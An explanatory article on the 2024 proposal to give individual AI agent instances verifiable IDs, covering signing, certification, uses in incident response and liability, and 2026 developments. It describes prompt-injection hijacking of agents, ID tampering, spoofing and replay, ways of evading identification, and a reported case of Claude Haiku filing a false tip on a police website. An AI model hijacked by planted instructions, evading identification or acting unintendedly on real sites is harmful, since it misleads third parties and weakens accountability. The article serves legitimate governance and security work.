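# "IDs for AI Systems": the 2024 proposal to identify individual AI instances

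## What does the paper propose, and why identify an instance?

AI systems can send emails and buy goods online, so they increasingly deal with people and companies other than their own users. These people may know that an AI is contacting them but not which AI it is, who runs it or whom to call if it malfunctions. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed that each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, carry an ID. The ID would contain a unique string, called the identifier, and would hold or link to attributes, which are pieces of information about the session and the system behind it, such as the name of the company running the system, a safety document or a record of past incidents.

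European law already deals with part of the problem. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*). But a person who reads such a notice still may not know which system it concerns. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who knows they are dealing with an AI but not that it is easier to attack than others. If they knew, they might check the system's actions more closely or refuse to deal with it. If the system caused harm, the victim might also have no lead to the organisation responsible.

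Alan Chan, the lead author, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. The nine co-authors include Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto and Peter Wills of the University of Oxford. They released a first version in June 2024 and a revised one in October. They recommend only "limited experimentation", mainly where an AI system could have a large effect on the world, such as by moving money or contacting real people. A company that lets AI systems make payments through its software could limit the number of requests from an instance without an ID, but should still give it access. The abstract of a shorter workshop version of *IDs for AI Systems* addresses this recommendation to deployers, the organisations that run AI systems for users, and to the companies whose services those systems use.

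### Where the idea came from

Yonadav Shavit and colleagues had raised the idea in 2023, in OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, as a way to deter misuse of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Nobody can stop every criminal from using an agent to scam strangers, but a criminal who expects investigators to trace the agent back may hold off. So they suggested giving each instance a unique identifier, "similar to business registrations", with information on the user behind it. They thought it might be best to keep identification optional in many settings, to limit surveillance, and to let third parties demand it where private data or money was at stake. They also noted that an identifier wouldn't help when the agent never presents itself to the victim, as when it helps a hacker develop an exploit.

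*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) took this further. Seven of the ten people who wrote the IDs paper also worked on this one. It treated "agent identifiers" as one of three ways to find out where and how people use AI agents, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could merely mark that some agent took part in an interaction, or it could point to one particular agent. The second kind would help more with reporting and investigating incidents, but the paper left the choice open.

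*IDs for AI Systems* chooses to identify the particular instance. Shavit and colleagues wanted the identifier to lead to a person, but Chan and colleagues would attach a user's identity perhaps only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure. A year later, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated the two functions, so that an agent's ID may or may not include a link to a person or company. They call this link "identity binding" and compare it to a car's licence plate.

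### What the analogies are meant to show

"IDs for AI Systems" argues largely by analogy, and its three main comparisons support different uses of IDs. Regulators and airlines can use an aircraft's tail number to look up its incident and maintenance history, which helps them judge whether it is safe. Serial numbers on consumer products help with redress, because they let makers recall faulty goods and help settle who is liable. A website's HTTPS certificate assures visitors that they have reached the genuine domain and lets the browser set up a secure connection. HTTPS is also a precedent for adoption, since it became the norm without a central enforcer after browser makers, search engine operators and other organisations pushed for it.

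Each identifier refers to one thing. A tail number refers to a particular Boeing 747, even if some of the records linked to it apply to every 747.

The aircraft comparison fits some AI systems much better than others. An aircraft flies for decades and builds up a history worth consulting, while a chat session may last ten minutes. Chan and colleagues accept this, and expect an instance's own incident record to matter more for future agents that act alone and persist for a long time. Consumers can now buy something similar called "dots", which OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as always-on agents that keep working between conversations, each with its own cloud computer. The comparison is also weak because anyone can duplicate a chat with a click, which is impossible with an aircraft, so an ID system for AI needs rules about copies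 that aviation never needed.

### Why existing identifiers do not do the job

A user might run three agents through one account on a hotel-booking site. The account distinguishes this user from other users, but the site cannot tell the three agents apart. An API token, the string that a program presents to gain access to a service, usually belongs to a user or a device and works only with that service. If one agent starts sending malformed requests, the site can revoke the token, but the agent can then move to another site, which cannot link it to those requests. A request could state the AI system's name, but any attacker could copy it.

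Chan and colleagues add in their 2025 paper that a token cannot connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. IP addresses do not help much either, since they may change and several people may share one.

Other tools answer different questions:

- System cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its test results, cover every session of that system alike. An ID could include one.
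- Watermarks are signals embedded in AI-generated text or images. They show that an AI produced the content, without information about which one, though a watermark could carry an ID.
- CAPTCHAs are tests meant to detect non-humans. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day skip them in exchange for presenting an ID.
- DOIs and ORCIDs, the permanent codes for digital objects and for researchers, do refer to particular things. But there is no reliable way to check that a code belongs to whoever presents it, a check for which an AI ID would need something like digital signatures.

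The objection to tokens is weaker inside a single service. A booking site could issue a separate token for every session, which would give it much of what an ID offers within its own business. A common identifier is more useful when one agent works across many services, or when agents deal with each other without going through a service.

### Systems and instances

"IDs for AI Systems" defines a system as a model together with the software that runs it and provides its functions to users. ChatGPT with GPT-4 and ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 are different systems. An instance is one running occurrence of a system, defined by its initial user and its history of interaction. The user may be a person, a group or another program. For most purposes, an instance is a chat session.

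Identifying instances is useful because information about a system should hold for all its users, whatever they type, but behaviour often varies between sessions. Suppose two travellers use the same booking assistant. One session reads a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and it starts sending the traveller's card details elsewhere. The other session works normally. The system card is equally accurate for both, so it can't be used to tell them apart. If each session had an ID, a hotel could refuse the hijacked one and keep serving the other, and an investigator would have a better chance of showing that a third party caused the harm. Sessions can also differ because users give different instructions, or because one sometimes malfunctions.

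The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues offers the process ID as a closer analogy than aircraft. A process ID is the number an operating system gives to each running program. An administrator can use it to restrict one misbehaving process and leave the others alone.

The definition assumes that, by default, what happens in one chat does not affect what happens in another. Chan and colleagues treat two instances as independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as the same user's bank account. They concede that this separation can fail, for example if two instances run on the same chip and one computation interferes with the other.

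Memory lets even more pass between conversations, and the 2024 working definition leaves it out. ChatGPT can refer to a user's earlier chats, and OpenAI improved that recall for paying users in January 2026. An instruction planted in one conversation might therefore turn up in the next. The 2025 definition adds an instance's tools and memory to its interaction history, which suits a dot well, since a dot keeps the same memory in the app and over text message. It is less clear how to treat two ordinary chats that share a memory, because they have separate histories but aren't independent of each other.

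### Which sessions keep their ID

For a deployer, the proposal is a set of rules for assigning identifiers. Each has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`, where all instances of a system share the first part and each instance has its own second part. Suppose a deployer runs a travel assistant with the system identifier `travel1`, and two of its users are Ana and Ben. The names and strings are invented, but the example otherwise follows the paper.

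| Event | Identifier | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Ana opens a new chat | `travel1:a1`, new | None |
| Ana reopens the saved chat a week later | `travel1:a1`, kept | None needed |
| Ana regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | `travel1:a1` and `travel1:a2`, separate | To the shared ancestor |
| The deployer's software merges Ana's chat with Ben's `travel1:b1` | `debate1:c1`, new | To `travel1:a1` and `travel1:b1` |
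| Ben trains the assistant further on his own data and opens a chat | `travel2:d1`, new system part | From `travel2` to `travel1` |

The reloaded chat keeps its ID because its earlier content and any past incidents still help to explain how it behaves. Chan and colleagues call this suggestion tentative and would also accept a new ID linked to the old one. The second option looks better when the underlying model has changed, because their rules then require a new system identifier, which is the first half of the ID. A user who reopens an old chat may well continue it on a different model, since OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026.

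Regeneration splits a conversation into two branches with a common past. After the split, neither branch need affect the other, so each gets its own ID. In the table, the first branch keeps the original ID. The paper does not say whether this is allowed, but it hardly matters as long as the IDs are linked. In 2024 the paper described the option of continuing along several branches as not yet implemented. ChatGPT added it in September 2025. According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT's new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025), a user picks a message and ChatGPT opens a new chat containing everything up to that point, leaving the original intact. OpenAI's own software makes the copy, so recording where it came from should be easy.

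A merge might be software that runs a debate between two users' instances and reports the result to both. The merged instance needs a new ID because the two originals can continue alongside it. Fine-tuning, or further training, can change how the system behaves in every later session, so the system part of the identifier changes. A description of the training data would also be informative, but users may expect that data to stay private, and "IDs for AI Systems" suggests that including it would need a stronger justification.

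These rules rely mainly on the links between instances. An instance that someone copies or builds on is an ancestor, and the new one is its descendant. If an attacker planted instructions in Ana's chat before the split, both branches contain them, so anyone dealing with `travel1:a2` has good reason to look up the incidents of `travel1:a1`. Trouble in one branch can also be a warning about the other. Links would also help investigators, for instance to trace a set of scam callers back to one user. However, the ancestor may be somebody else's conversation, and privacy may be a reason to leave its details out. "IDs for AI Systems" acknowledges this limit but doesn't resolve it.

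### What a deployer cannot see

All of this assumes that the deployer notices when a new instance is created. Suppose Ana writes a program that books a hotel room by questioning two instances, each run by a different deployer, and combining their answers. The program is the instance that matters to the hotel, but each deployer sees only an ordinary session, and neither can issue an ID for the combination. Chan and colleagues had already warned in their visibility paper that a malicious user could assemble an agent this way to avoid detection by the authorities.

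Ana can get much the same result without programming by pasting the text of an old conversation into a new chat. The new instance has the old context, including anything harmful in it, but its identifier is new and lists no ancestor. A deployer could search for such copies by comparing the inputs of different instances from the same user. Chan and colleagues regard that as more invasive and perhaps suitable only for high-stakes uses. The search could also miss copies made from a user's second account, and in October 2026 OpenAI began letting people stay signed in to two accounts on its mobile apps. A bank that receives an ID without ancestors therefore cannot infer that the instance started without earlier context.

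## What would an ID contain, and who would issue and check it?

From the identifier `travel1:a1`, a hotel learns only which session it is dealing with. Anything else has to come from the attributes, which Chan and colleagues sort into four categories:

- Behaviour covers past conduct, mainly incidents.
- Properties include the contents of the system card and the results of safety tests.
- Context is material that shapes the session, such as external memory or the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.
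- Relationships are links to instances or systems that this one created or runs, or that created it.

Information about a session's behaviour and properties is directly relevant to deciding whether to interact with it. Its context can reveal a jailbreak, which is text written to get a model past its safeguards. Information about relationships between instances is more useful to investigators, who can use it to trace instances back to a common origin.

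An attribute can describe a single session or millions of them. An incident record for the travel assistant might cover Ana's chat alone, everything Ana has done with the assistant, or every session of `travel1`. Chan and colleagues also suggest narrower selections, such as all incidents in sessions whose system prompts contain harmful instructions, or all incidents between hospitals and the version of GPT-4 dated 9 April 2024. A record of Ana's chat would be the most relevant to the hotel, but after ten minutes it will almost certainly be empty. The record for `travel1` will contain more but reveal less about Ana's session.

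Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes for a first trial: a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of ancestors and descendants. The card and the database would be identical for every session of the travel assistant, so only the ancestor and descendant IDs would be specific to Ana's chat. They see these IDs as a simple way to test whether identifying instances is useful. A separate incident record for each instance could come later.

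### Who sees the ID

The user, the service provider and any other instance in the interaction would receive the ID directly. A service would find it in the request, and a user could see it by hovering over an icon in the chat window. Two agents might check each other's IDs before exchanging anything else, as a browser and a website can when they set up a secure connection. Auditors and regulators would get the ID later, from one of these parties or from records. Unintended recipients might also get it, for example after a data breach.

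Some people are affected by an AI system they never deal with. If Ana's assistant pays the hotel through her bank, the bank receives the ID, and Chan and colleagues think the bank should show it to the hotel as well. A social media post has little room for an ID, so the company that connects the AI system to the platform would have to persuade the platform to store the ID as metadata behind a visible icon.

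Deployers could also disclose attributes selectively, for example by revealing a user's name only to government authorities. This is harder with a system prompt, because the same text can contain private details and a jailbreak. The deployer could examine the prompt and report only whether it contains a jailbreak, but the hotel would then have to rely on the deployer's judgement. Selective disclosure also does little to stop people who receive the information from passing it on. Chan and colleagues leave open how long an ID should stay available after the session ends, but note that financial institutions, for instance, must keep records for set periods.

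### What it takes to trust an ID

An ID is easy to fake unless it comes with some proof of origin. "IDs for AI Systems" proposes a digital signature for this purpose. A deployer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a piece of data. Anyone with the public key can then check that the deployer signed the data and that nobody has changed it since.

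Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before a recipient can trust an ID:

| Condition | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The ID arrives as its author sent it | Tampering: an attacker alters the ID on the way | The signature no longer matches the ID |
| The stated author really wrote it | ID spoofing: an attacker invents an ID and puts a deployer's name on it | The attacker lacks the deployer's private key |
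| The ID belongs to the instance in question | Instance spoofing: an attacker attaches a genuine ID to another instance | The signature covers the instance's output as well as the ID |
| The recipient trusts the author | None listed | Set aside |

"IDs for AI Systems" calls an ID "verifiable" if it withstands tampering and both kinds of spoofing. The definition doesn't cover whether the ID's author deserves trust or whether the attributes are accurate. A verifiable ID can therefore still be wrong, since even an honest deployer can link to the wrong document. For example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original system card. A valid signature on an ID with that card would have proved only that OpenAI issued the ID.

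### How a deployer would sign

In the June 2024 version, Chan and colleagues describe a signing scheme for deployers that resembles the digital certificates of websites:

1. When Ana opens a chat, the deployer generates an ID for it.
2. Each time the instance produces an output, the deployer computes a hash of the output, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the output changes. It signs the ID and the hash together.
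3. The deployer sends the ID, the signature and the output to the recipient, who can check them against the deployer's public key.

Every output needs its own signature, even if the ID stays the same all day. If the deployer signed the ID only once, anyone who had seen it could attach the ID and signature to requests from a different AI system. Websites don't have this problem because an impostor who copies a site's certificate still lacks the private key needed to set up the secure connection.

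The deployer must also decide how much of the output to sign. Suppose Ana's assistant asks her bank to pay for a room and sends the request in JSON, a common text format for exchanging data between programs:

```json
{"pay_to": "Hotel Miramar", "amount": 240, "currency": "EUR"}
```

If the deployer signed only the ID and the closing brace, an attacker could replace the hotel's name and change 240 to 9000. The signature would still be valid because neither signed part has changed. If the deployer signs the whole request, changing a single character produces a different hash and the bank's check fails. Chan and colleagues suggest generally signing at least one "functional unit", which is enough content to be complete for the recipient. For a bank this is the entire request, and for a person in a chat it is everything since that person's last message.

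The same check also fails after a harmless edit. The signature becomes invalid if a program adds a space to the request or a user deletes a comma from an email that the assistant drafted. Chan and colleagues expect less trouble with requests that go straight from an AI system to a service, and they conclude that any early ID requirements should be minimal. RFC 8785, an internet specification from 2020, describes how both sides can convert the JSON to one standard layout before signing and checking, which solves the problem of added spaces but not of edited emails.

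The scheme as described also does not protect against replay. An attacker who captured the signed payment request could send it again unchanged, and the signature would still be valid. The bank could refuse the duplicate if the signed part of each request included a unique number.

### Who vouches for the deployer

The bank also needs to know that a public key belongs to the deployer. A certificate authority would confirm this, as it does for websites. Chan and colleagues would either use the existing authorities or have a group of civil society and industry organisations start a new one. The new one could delegate its authority to deployers whose identity it had checked.

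Attackers would have a strong reason to target any such authority, because compromising it would let them issue IDs for any AI system and so pass off a malicious one as a system that banks trust. Chan and colleagues also worry that an authority might collude with the owners of the keys when the stakes are high. They mention smart contracts as an alternative. These are programs that run on a shared ledger and could issue signatures without a central authority, but in 2024 they still needed a lot of computing power and lacked well-tested software.

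There may also be more than one deployer. Suppose a travel company builds its assistant on a model that a second company runs. The second company issues an ID for its own instance, and the travel company should link to that ID or copy its contents into its own ID so that the hotel can find out which model is behind the assistant. The travel company will probably rework the model's output before sending it on, which invalidates the original signature. It would then have to sign the final version itself and vouch for its changes. Chan and colleagues leave most questions about such chains to later work.

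### Systems that users run themselves

Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home has no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues put people who run models on rented hardware in the same group. The proposal gives compute providers, which rent out that hardware, no role in issuing IDs. It mentions know-your-customer checks, in which a company establishes who its customers are, only as a possible source of information about a user's identity.

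For this setting, the certificate authority does the signing in the June 2024 version, with help from an AI framework. A framework is software for running AI systems, such as AutoGPT or Hugging Face's transformers library. The user opens an account with the authority and logs in through the framework. When the user starts an instance, the framework requests an identifier for it, then sends each unit of output to the authority in encrypted form. The authority signs the identifier together with a hash of the output, and the framework attaches the ID and signature. Signing a hash is meant to keep the text private.

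This is far more work than certifying websites. A website's certificate stays valid for weeks or months, but here the authority would have to respond to every output. If it went offline, no user-run agent could get a new signature.

The authority also cannot tell from a hash whether an AI system wrote the text, so a user could get the authority to sign anything. Chan and colleagues suggest that it might accept requests only from approved frameworks. It could enforce this through remote attestation, in which one computer proves to another what software it is running. But users could then no longer freely modify a framework, and a slow approval process might leave them with outdated versions. People who write their own code could still create instances in ways that the framework does not detect.

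Even with all this in place, only the identifier would be verifiable. Anyone can upload a system to Hugging Face anonymously and write whatever they like in its documentation. Chan and colleagues think recipients might therefore prefer well-known systems, which would reduce the need for further checks. None of the frameworks had the necessary functions in 2024, and the October version of the paper leaves user-run systems to future work.

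### What exists now

Several identity schemes for agents now exist, at least as proposals. Most identify something larger than a session. The table includes 2026 advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Scheme | What it identifies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | An instance, with an optional link to a person or company | Proposed |
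| Web Bot Auth | Usually the company that runs the agent | In use |
| SPIFFE | A program deployed for one purpose, including all its running copies | In use inside companies |
| WIMSE | A running program, within or across companies | Standard in development |
| NIST's advice | An agent, tied to the user or system that operates it | Guidance only |
| Binding Agent ID | A user and the program that this user runs | Prototype |

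*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the 2025 follow-up by Chan, Wei and colleagues, adds certification to identity binding and agent IDs. Certification lets someone make claims about an agent's behaviour or properties that others can check. A bank could then vouch for the customer while a testing company vouches for the agent. Certification also addresses the question of accuracy, which the 2024 scheme set aside, although certifiers can be wrong too.

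Of the systems now in use, Web Bot Auth is the closest to the 2024 scheme for deployers. A company publishes its public keys on its own website, and its agents sign their web requests. Because the keys sit on an ordinary HTTPS site, the existing certificate authorities vouch for them indirectly. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025, and Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, checks such signatures for its customers. But the signature only shows the hotel that a request comes from OpenAI. If an attacker hijacks Ben's session, the hotel cannot use the signature to block Ben's agent while still serving Ana's.

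The 2025 drafts of Web Bot Auth also require the signature to cover the site's address but not the body of the request, where a payment instruction would be. The encrypted connection protects the body on its way to the bank. But if Ana later disputed the payment, the bank could not use the signature to prove what her agent had asked for, whereas the 2024 scheme would give it that proof.

Reyzelman (2026) objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity layer now emerging on the web will show a site who is visiting but not whether to let them in. System cards and incident records would help with that decision, but neither they nor any other attribute that Chan and colleagues give as an example would show what Ana has allowed her agent to do. An ID may not be the right place for that information, because, as Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify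 an AI Agent?*, a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without knowing who granted that authority.

Standards bodies are still debating how specific an agent's identity should be. NIST's February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asks whether the information in that identity should be fixed or depend on the task. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argued in NIST's *Back to the Future* in August that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, and that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) observes that the same agent may switch between acting for its user and acting independently. Giving the agent its own credentials is useful partly because a log with only the user's name would not show which it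 was doing.

Fisher and Galluzzo think companies can already identify many of their own agents with existing tools such as SPIFFE. Consumer agents are harder to identify, because people often give an agent their own password and the service may then mistake the agent for the user. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is working on separate credentials for agents, but NIST describes this work as at an early stage. Agents on a user's own computer pose a similar problem when they run under that user's account. Many people expect cloud deployments to be more secure, partly because the hardware there can help confirm what is running. This could give compute providers a role they lack in the 2024 proposal.

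The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has separately taken up the distinction between system and instance. At its November 2026 meeting, the group for WIMSE met with the group for OAuth, a standard that lets users give an application limited access to their accounts. Flanagan reports that they discussed how OAuth's identifiers had blurred the difference between a piece of software and a particular instance of it. This becomes a practical problem when an agent creates a sub-agent, because the service has to decide what information it needs about the sub-agent. A separate exploratory session dealt with tracing how agents delegate tasks.

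*Binding Agent ID* (2025) instead proposes identifying user-run agents by combining a biometric check of the user, an identity record on a blockchain, and a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced the result. The recipient can check this proof directly, so no authority has to approve the framework or sign each output. But producing such a proof generally takes far longer than running the program. The scheme also treats the program's code as the agent's identity, so two sessions of the same program under the same user would share an identity.

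## What would IDs be used for, and who would demand them?

Chan and colleagues describe three hypothetical scenarios in which an ID would help. In each, they compare using an ID with what people could do without one, and concede some weaknesses. They also expect IDs to help settle who is liable for harm, but offer no scenario for that.

### Shutting down a malfunctioning agent

In the first scenario, whose idea Chan and colleagues credit to Jonathan Zittrain, a user runs an agent that recommends films, products and other things across many platforms. The agent shows its ID to every service it uses. Then it malfunctions, perhaps by chance or perhaps because of a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Without the user noticing, it spams forums, overloads websites or attacks other agents. The response has four steps:

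1. The affected services flag the agent's behaviour and block it.
2. They find the deployer through the ID and report the problem.
3. The deployer receives several reports about the same ID and investigates.
4. If necessary, the deployer shuts the agent down and tells the user.

Without IDs, a service could revoke an agent's API token or block its IP address, which would protect only that service. It could also alert the user, who could then stop the agent. Chan and colleagues see IDs as a backup for when users are careless or have many agents running in the background.

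The main gain is in the third step. A website that receives a burst of malformed requests may not know whether anyone else has the same problem. If ten websites report `travel1:b1`, the deployer knows that the fault is probably in Ben's session and can find that session immediately. But the reports might add little if the deployer's own monitoring catches the flood first, or if a deployer that monitors its agents badly also ignores reports. Chan and colleagues concede that deployers could be unresponsive, and are unsure how much harm this kind of disruption would do.

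### Certifying that nobody has hijacked an agent

In the second scenario, the owners of two agents don't know each other. Suppose Ana wants to send her passport details to a stranger's agent, but worries that an attacker has hijacked it. A third party she trusts, such as the deployer or an auditor, scans the agent's interaction history for prompt injections while the agent is running. If the scan finds none, the third party adds a certification to the agent's ID, and Ana sends her details after seeing it.

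Even if the third party sent the certification straight to Ana, she would need an identifier to know that it refers to the agent she is dealing with. This scenario is the best argument for identifying instances, because Ana could not learn from a certificate for the whole system whether an attacker had hijacked this one session.

Chan and colleagues concede that privacy is a weakness, since the third party would see the agent's entire history. They hope for auditing methods that reveal less. Alternatively, the auditor could test how the agent behaves at that moment and link the results to the ID. Such tests might miss a planted instruction that takes effect only in certain situations, such as when the agent receives a passport number.

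Either kind of check also goes out of date quickly. An agent that passes at noon may read a malicious web page five minutes later. Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* includes revoking claims in its description of certification. Revocation would help if someone discovers the attack in time and Ana checks again before she sends anything.

Ana also needs a reason to trust the certifier. The same paper cites evidence that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than websites without one. This can happen when a seal is easy to get, because a dubious website has more to gain from it than one that customers already trust. Certificates for agents could likewise attract dubious deployers, especially if certifiers depend on fees from the deployers they assess. The scenario even allows a deployer to certify its own agents. A certificate would be more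 convincing if the certifier had something to lose by being wrong, for instance if it had to compensate Ana.

### Tracing scam calls

In the third scenario, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different deployers, and each one makes calls through a telephone service. The investigation would go as follows:

1. The telephone service receives each sub-agent's ID, which names the deployer and links to the original agent.
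2. The service stores the ID with its record of the call.
3. Victims complain, and the telephone company notifies the police.
4. The police look up the call records and contact the deployers, perhaps with a warrant for their logs.
5. The links between the IDs lead to the original agent, and the deployer's records lead to the user.

The police could instead ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' IP addresses, if the telephone company had recorded them. That could take more time and might need a warrant. Chan and colleagues conservatively estimate that IDs would save time here, but would not necessarily enable an otherwise impossible investigation.

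Even the saving in time depends on the scammer's cooperation. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a scammer could choose deployers that don't issue IDs, or run the agents without a deployer. They answer that the telephone company could refuse access to any agent without an ID. But the company would then have to recognise that a customer is using an AI system, which a scammer has good reason to hide. The links between agents could also fail, because the sub-agents may run with several deployers, and each would need to learn which agent made the request.

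A link from the call to a person would be more useful to the police than a link to another agent. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest, under the heading of identity binding, that internet calls by an agent could carry the identity of whoever controls it. This identity need not be public, they add. Only authorised parties might see it, or the person called might learn only that some real person is responsible.

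### What an ID could contribute to a liability case

"IDs for AI Systems" suggests in its introduction and conclusion that IDs could help allocate liability, such as when a third party has hijacked an instance. The paper cites legal scholarship on AI liability but contains no legal analysis of its own.

Suppose Ana's assistant pays €9,000 for a hotel room she never wanted. If the deployer signed the request together with the ID, the bank can show which instance sent the request (`travel1:a1`) and which company ran it. But the ID would be the same whether Ana gave a careless instruction, an attacker planted text on the hotel's website, or the deployer released a faulty update.

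| Question | What an ID could contribute | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which instance acted? | The identifier, signed together with the request | The bank's copy of the request |
| Who deployed it? | The deployer's name and signature | Usually none |
| Who was using it? | Often nothing, since a link to the user is optional | The deployer's account records |
| Had someone hijacked it? | Perhaps an earlier incident or a certificate | The session's history |
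| Was anyone at fault? | Safety documents that the parties could have consulted | Instructions, safeguards, and the legal duties of each party |

An ID would therefore help most at the start of a case, when the victim doesn't know whom to sue. If the ID linked to several similar incidents and the bank paid anyway, the deployer might also argue that the bank could have seen the warning and shares the blame. Whether that argument works depends on what the law expects a bank to check.

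In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could also provide evidence of whether an agent entered into a contract on someone's behalf. A name attached to the agent is only a starting point for assigning responsibility because, as they note, several parties may share it, such as the employee who uses the agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both.

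### Why anyone would present an ID

Deployers would have to build the ID system, and users would give up some privacy, but much of the benefit would go to the people they deal with. The first deployer to issue IDs might gain very little. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas tools for supervising an agent or undoing its mistakes help even if few others adopt them.

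Chan and colleagues expect demand for IDs to come from three sources. One is governments, which want to prevent fraud and already require identity checks for certain financial transactions. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID when an AI system makes a large payment.

To reduce abuse, service providers could offer plugins (programs that connect AI systems to a service) that work only with an ID. Since anyone can write a plugin that doesn't require one, providers could also limit how many requests they accept from each client without an ID. This would restrict an agent sending thousands of requests without affecting a person booking a single room.

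Plugins looked more promising in 2024, when AI systems had trouble using ordinary web pages. Shopping agents now browse the same pages as human customers, so they don't need a plugin. For such agents, Chan and colleagues suggest tests similar to CAPTCHAs, with an ID required from any visitor that fails. But more capable agents are more likely to pass as human and avoid the requirement. Chan and colleagues regard the tests as temporary, until services have better ways to establish that a visitor is a person.

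The third source of pressure is everyone else who deals with AI systems. Large companies could reduce their dealings with agents that have no ID. A software assistant could do the same for individuals by checking other agents' IDs and rejecting unsafe interactions, much as browsers warn people about websites without a valid HTTPS certificate. But websites had little to lose by adopting HTTPS, while a service may block an agent that identifies itself.

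Chan and colleagues do not want universal requirements, because IDs bring costs and risks of their own. They would start with large payments and contact with humans:

- For large financial transactions, such as purchases, stock trades and transfers, an ID could help a provider turn away systems that are likely to make mistakes and investigate any that do. The paper sets no threshold for "large".
- Services for contacting humans include telephone and messaging services and crowdwork platforms, where people do small tasks for pay. An AI system that can persuade people to act for it could have far more influence than it has alone.

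### Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves

Amazon's terms of service already require AI agents to identify themselves, for example through a user-agent string, and restrict them to the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). A user-agent string is a line of text that names the software visiting a site. It is much less than an AI ID because it normally names a product rather than a session, and any program can copy it.

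Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and obtained a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

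The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, but only the customer's own browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

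The ruling is narrow and does not give agents a right to stay anonymous. A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. But those terms bind the customer, and Perplexity decides whether Comet identifies itself.

Amazon has since relied more on contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also just begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details (Constantin 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords.

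Chan and colleagues were right that service providers would want agents to identify themselves. But they expected an ID to improve an agent's access, whereas Perplexity had good reason to think that Comet would lose access if it identified itself. Amazon has commercial motives as well as security concerns. For instance, it objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A rule that lets platforms demand IDs might therefore need to limit the grounds for refusing identified agents.

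The dispute also provides little evidence of demand for instance-level IDs. Amazon wants to recognise and exclude whole products, and a product's name is enough for that. It even blocked Muse without Meta's cooperation.

IDs would not resolve the case's liability questions either, because everyone involved already knows who made Comet and they disagree about what follows from that. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for harm). A software industry group that supports Amazon argued that the August decision leaves it unclear when an agent's operator must answer for what the agent does (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users,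 who might now face claims themselves.

### Two incidents in 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on cases in which its model Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was sent, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

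A police tip line is a way of contacting humans, so it is one of the settings where Chan and colleagues would start. Anthropic ran the model, so it would have had to attach the ID. But the proposal mainly concerns systems that deployers run for users, and a company might not think to include its own tests. The police website would also have needed software to read the ID. It could hardly have turned away everyone without one, since tip lines need to hear from people who want to stay anonymous.

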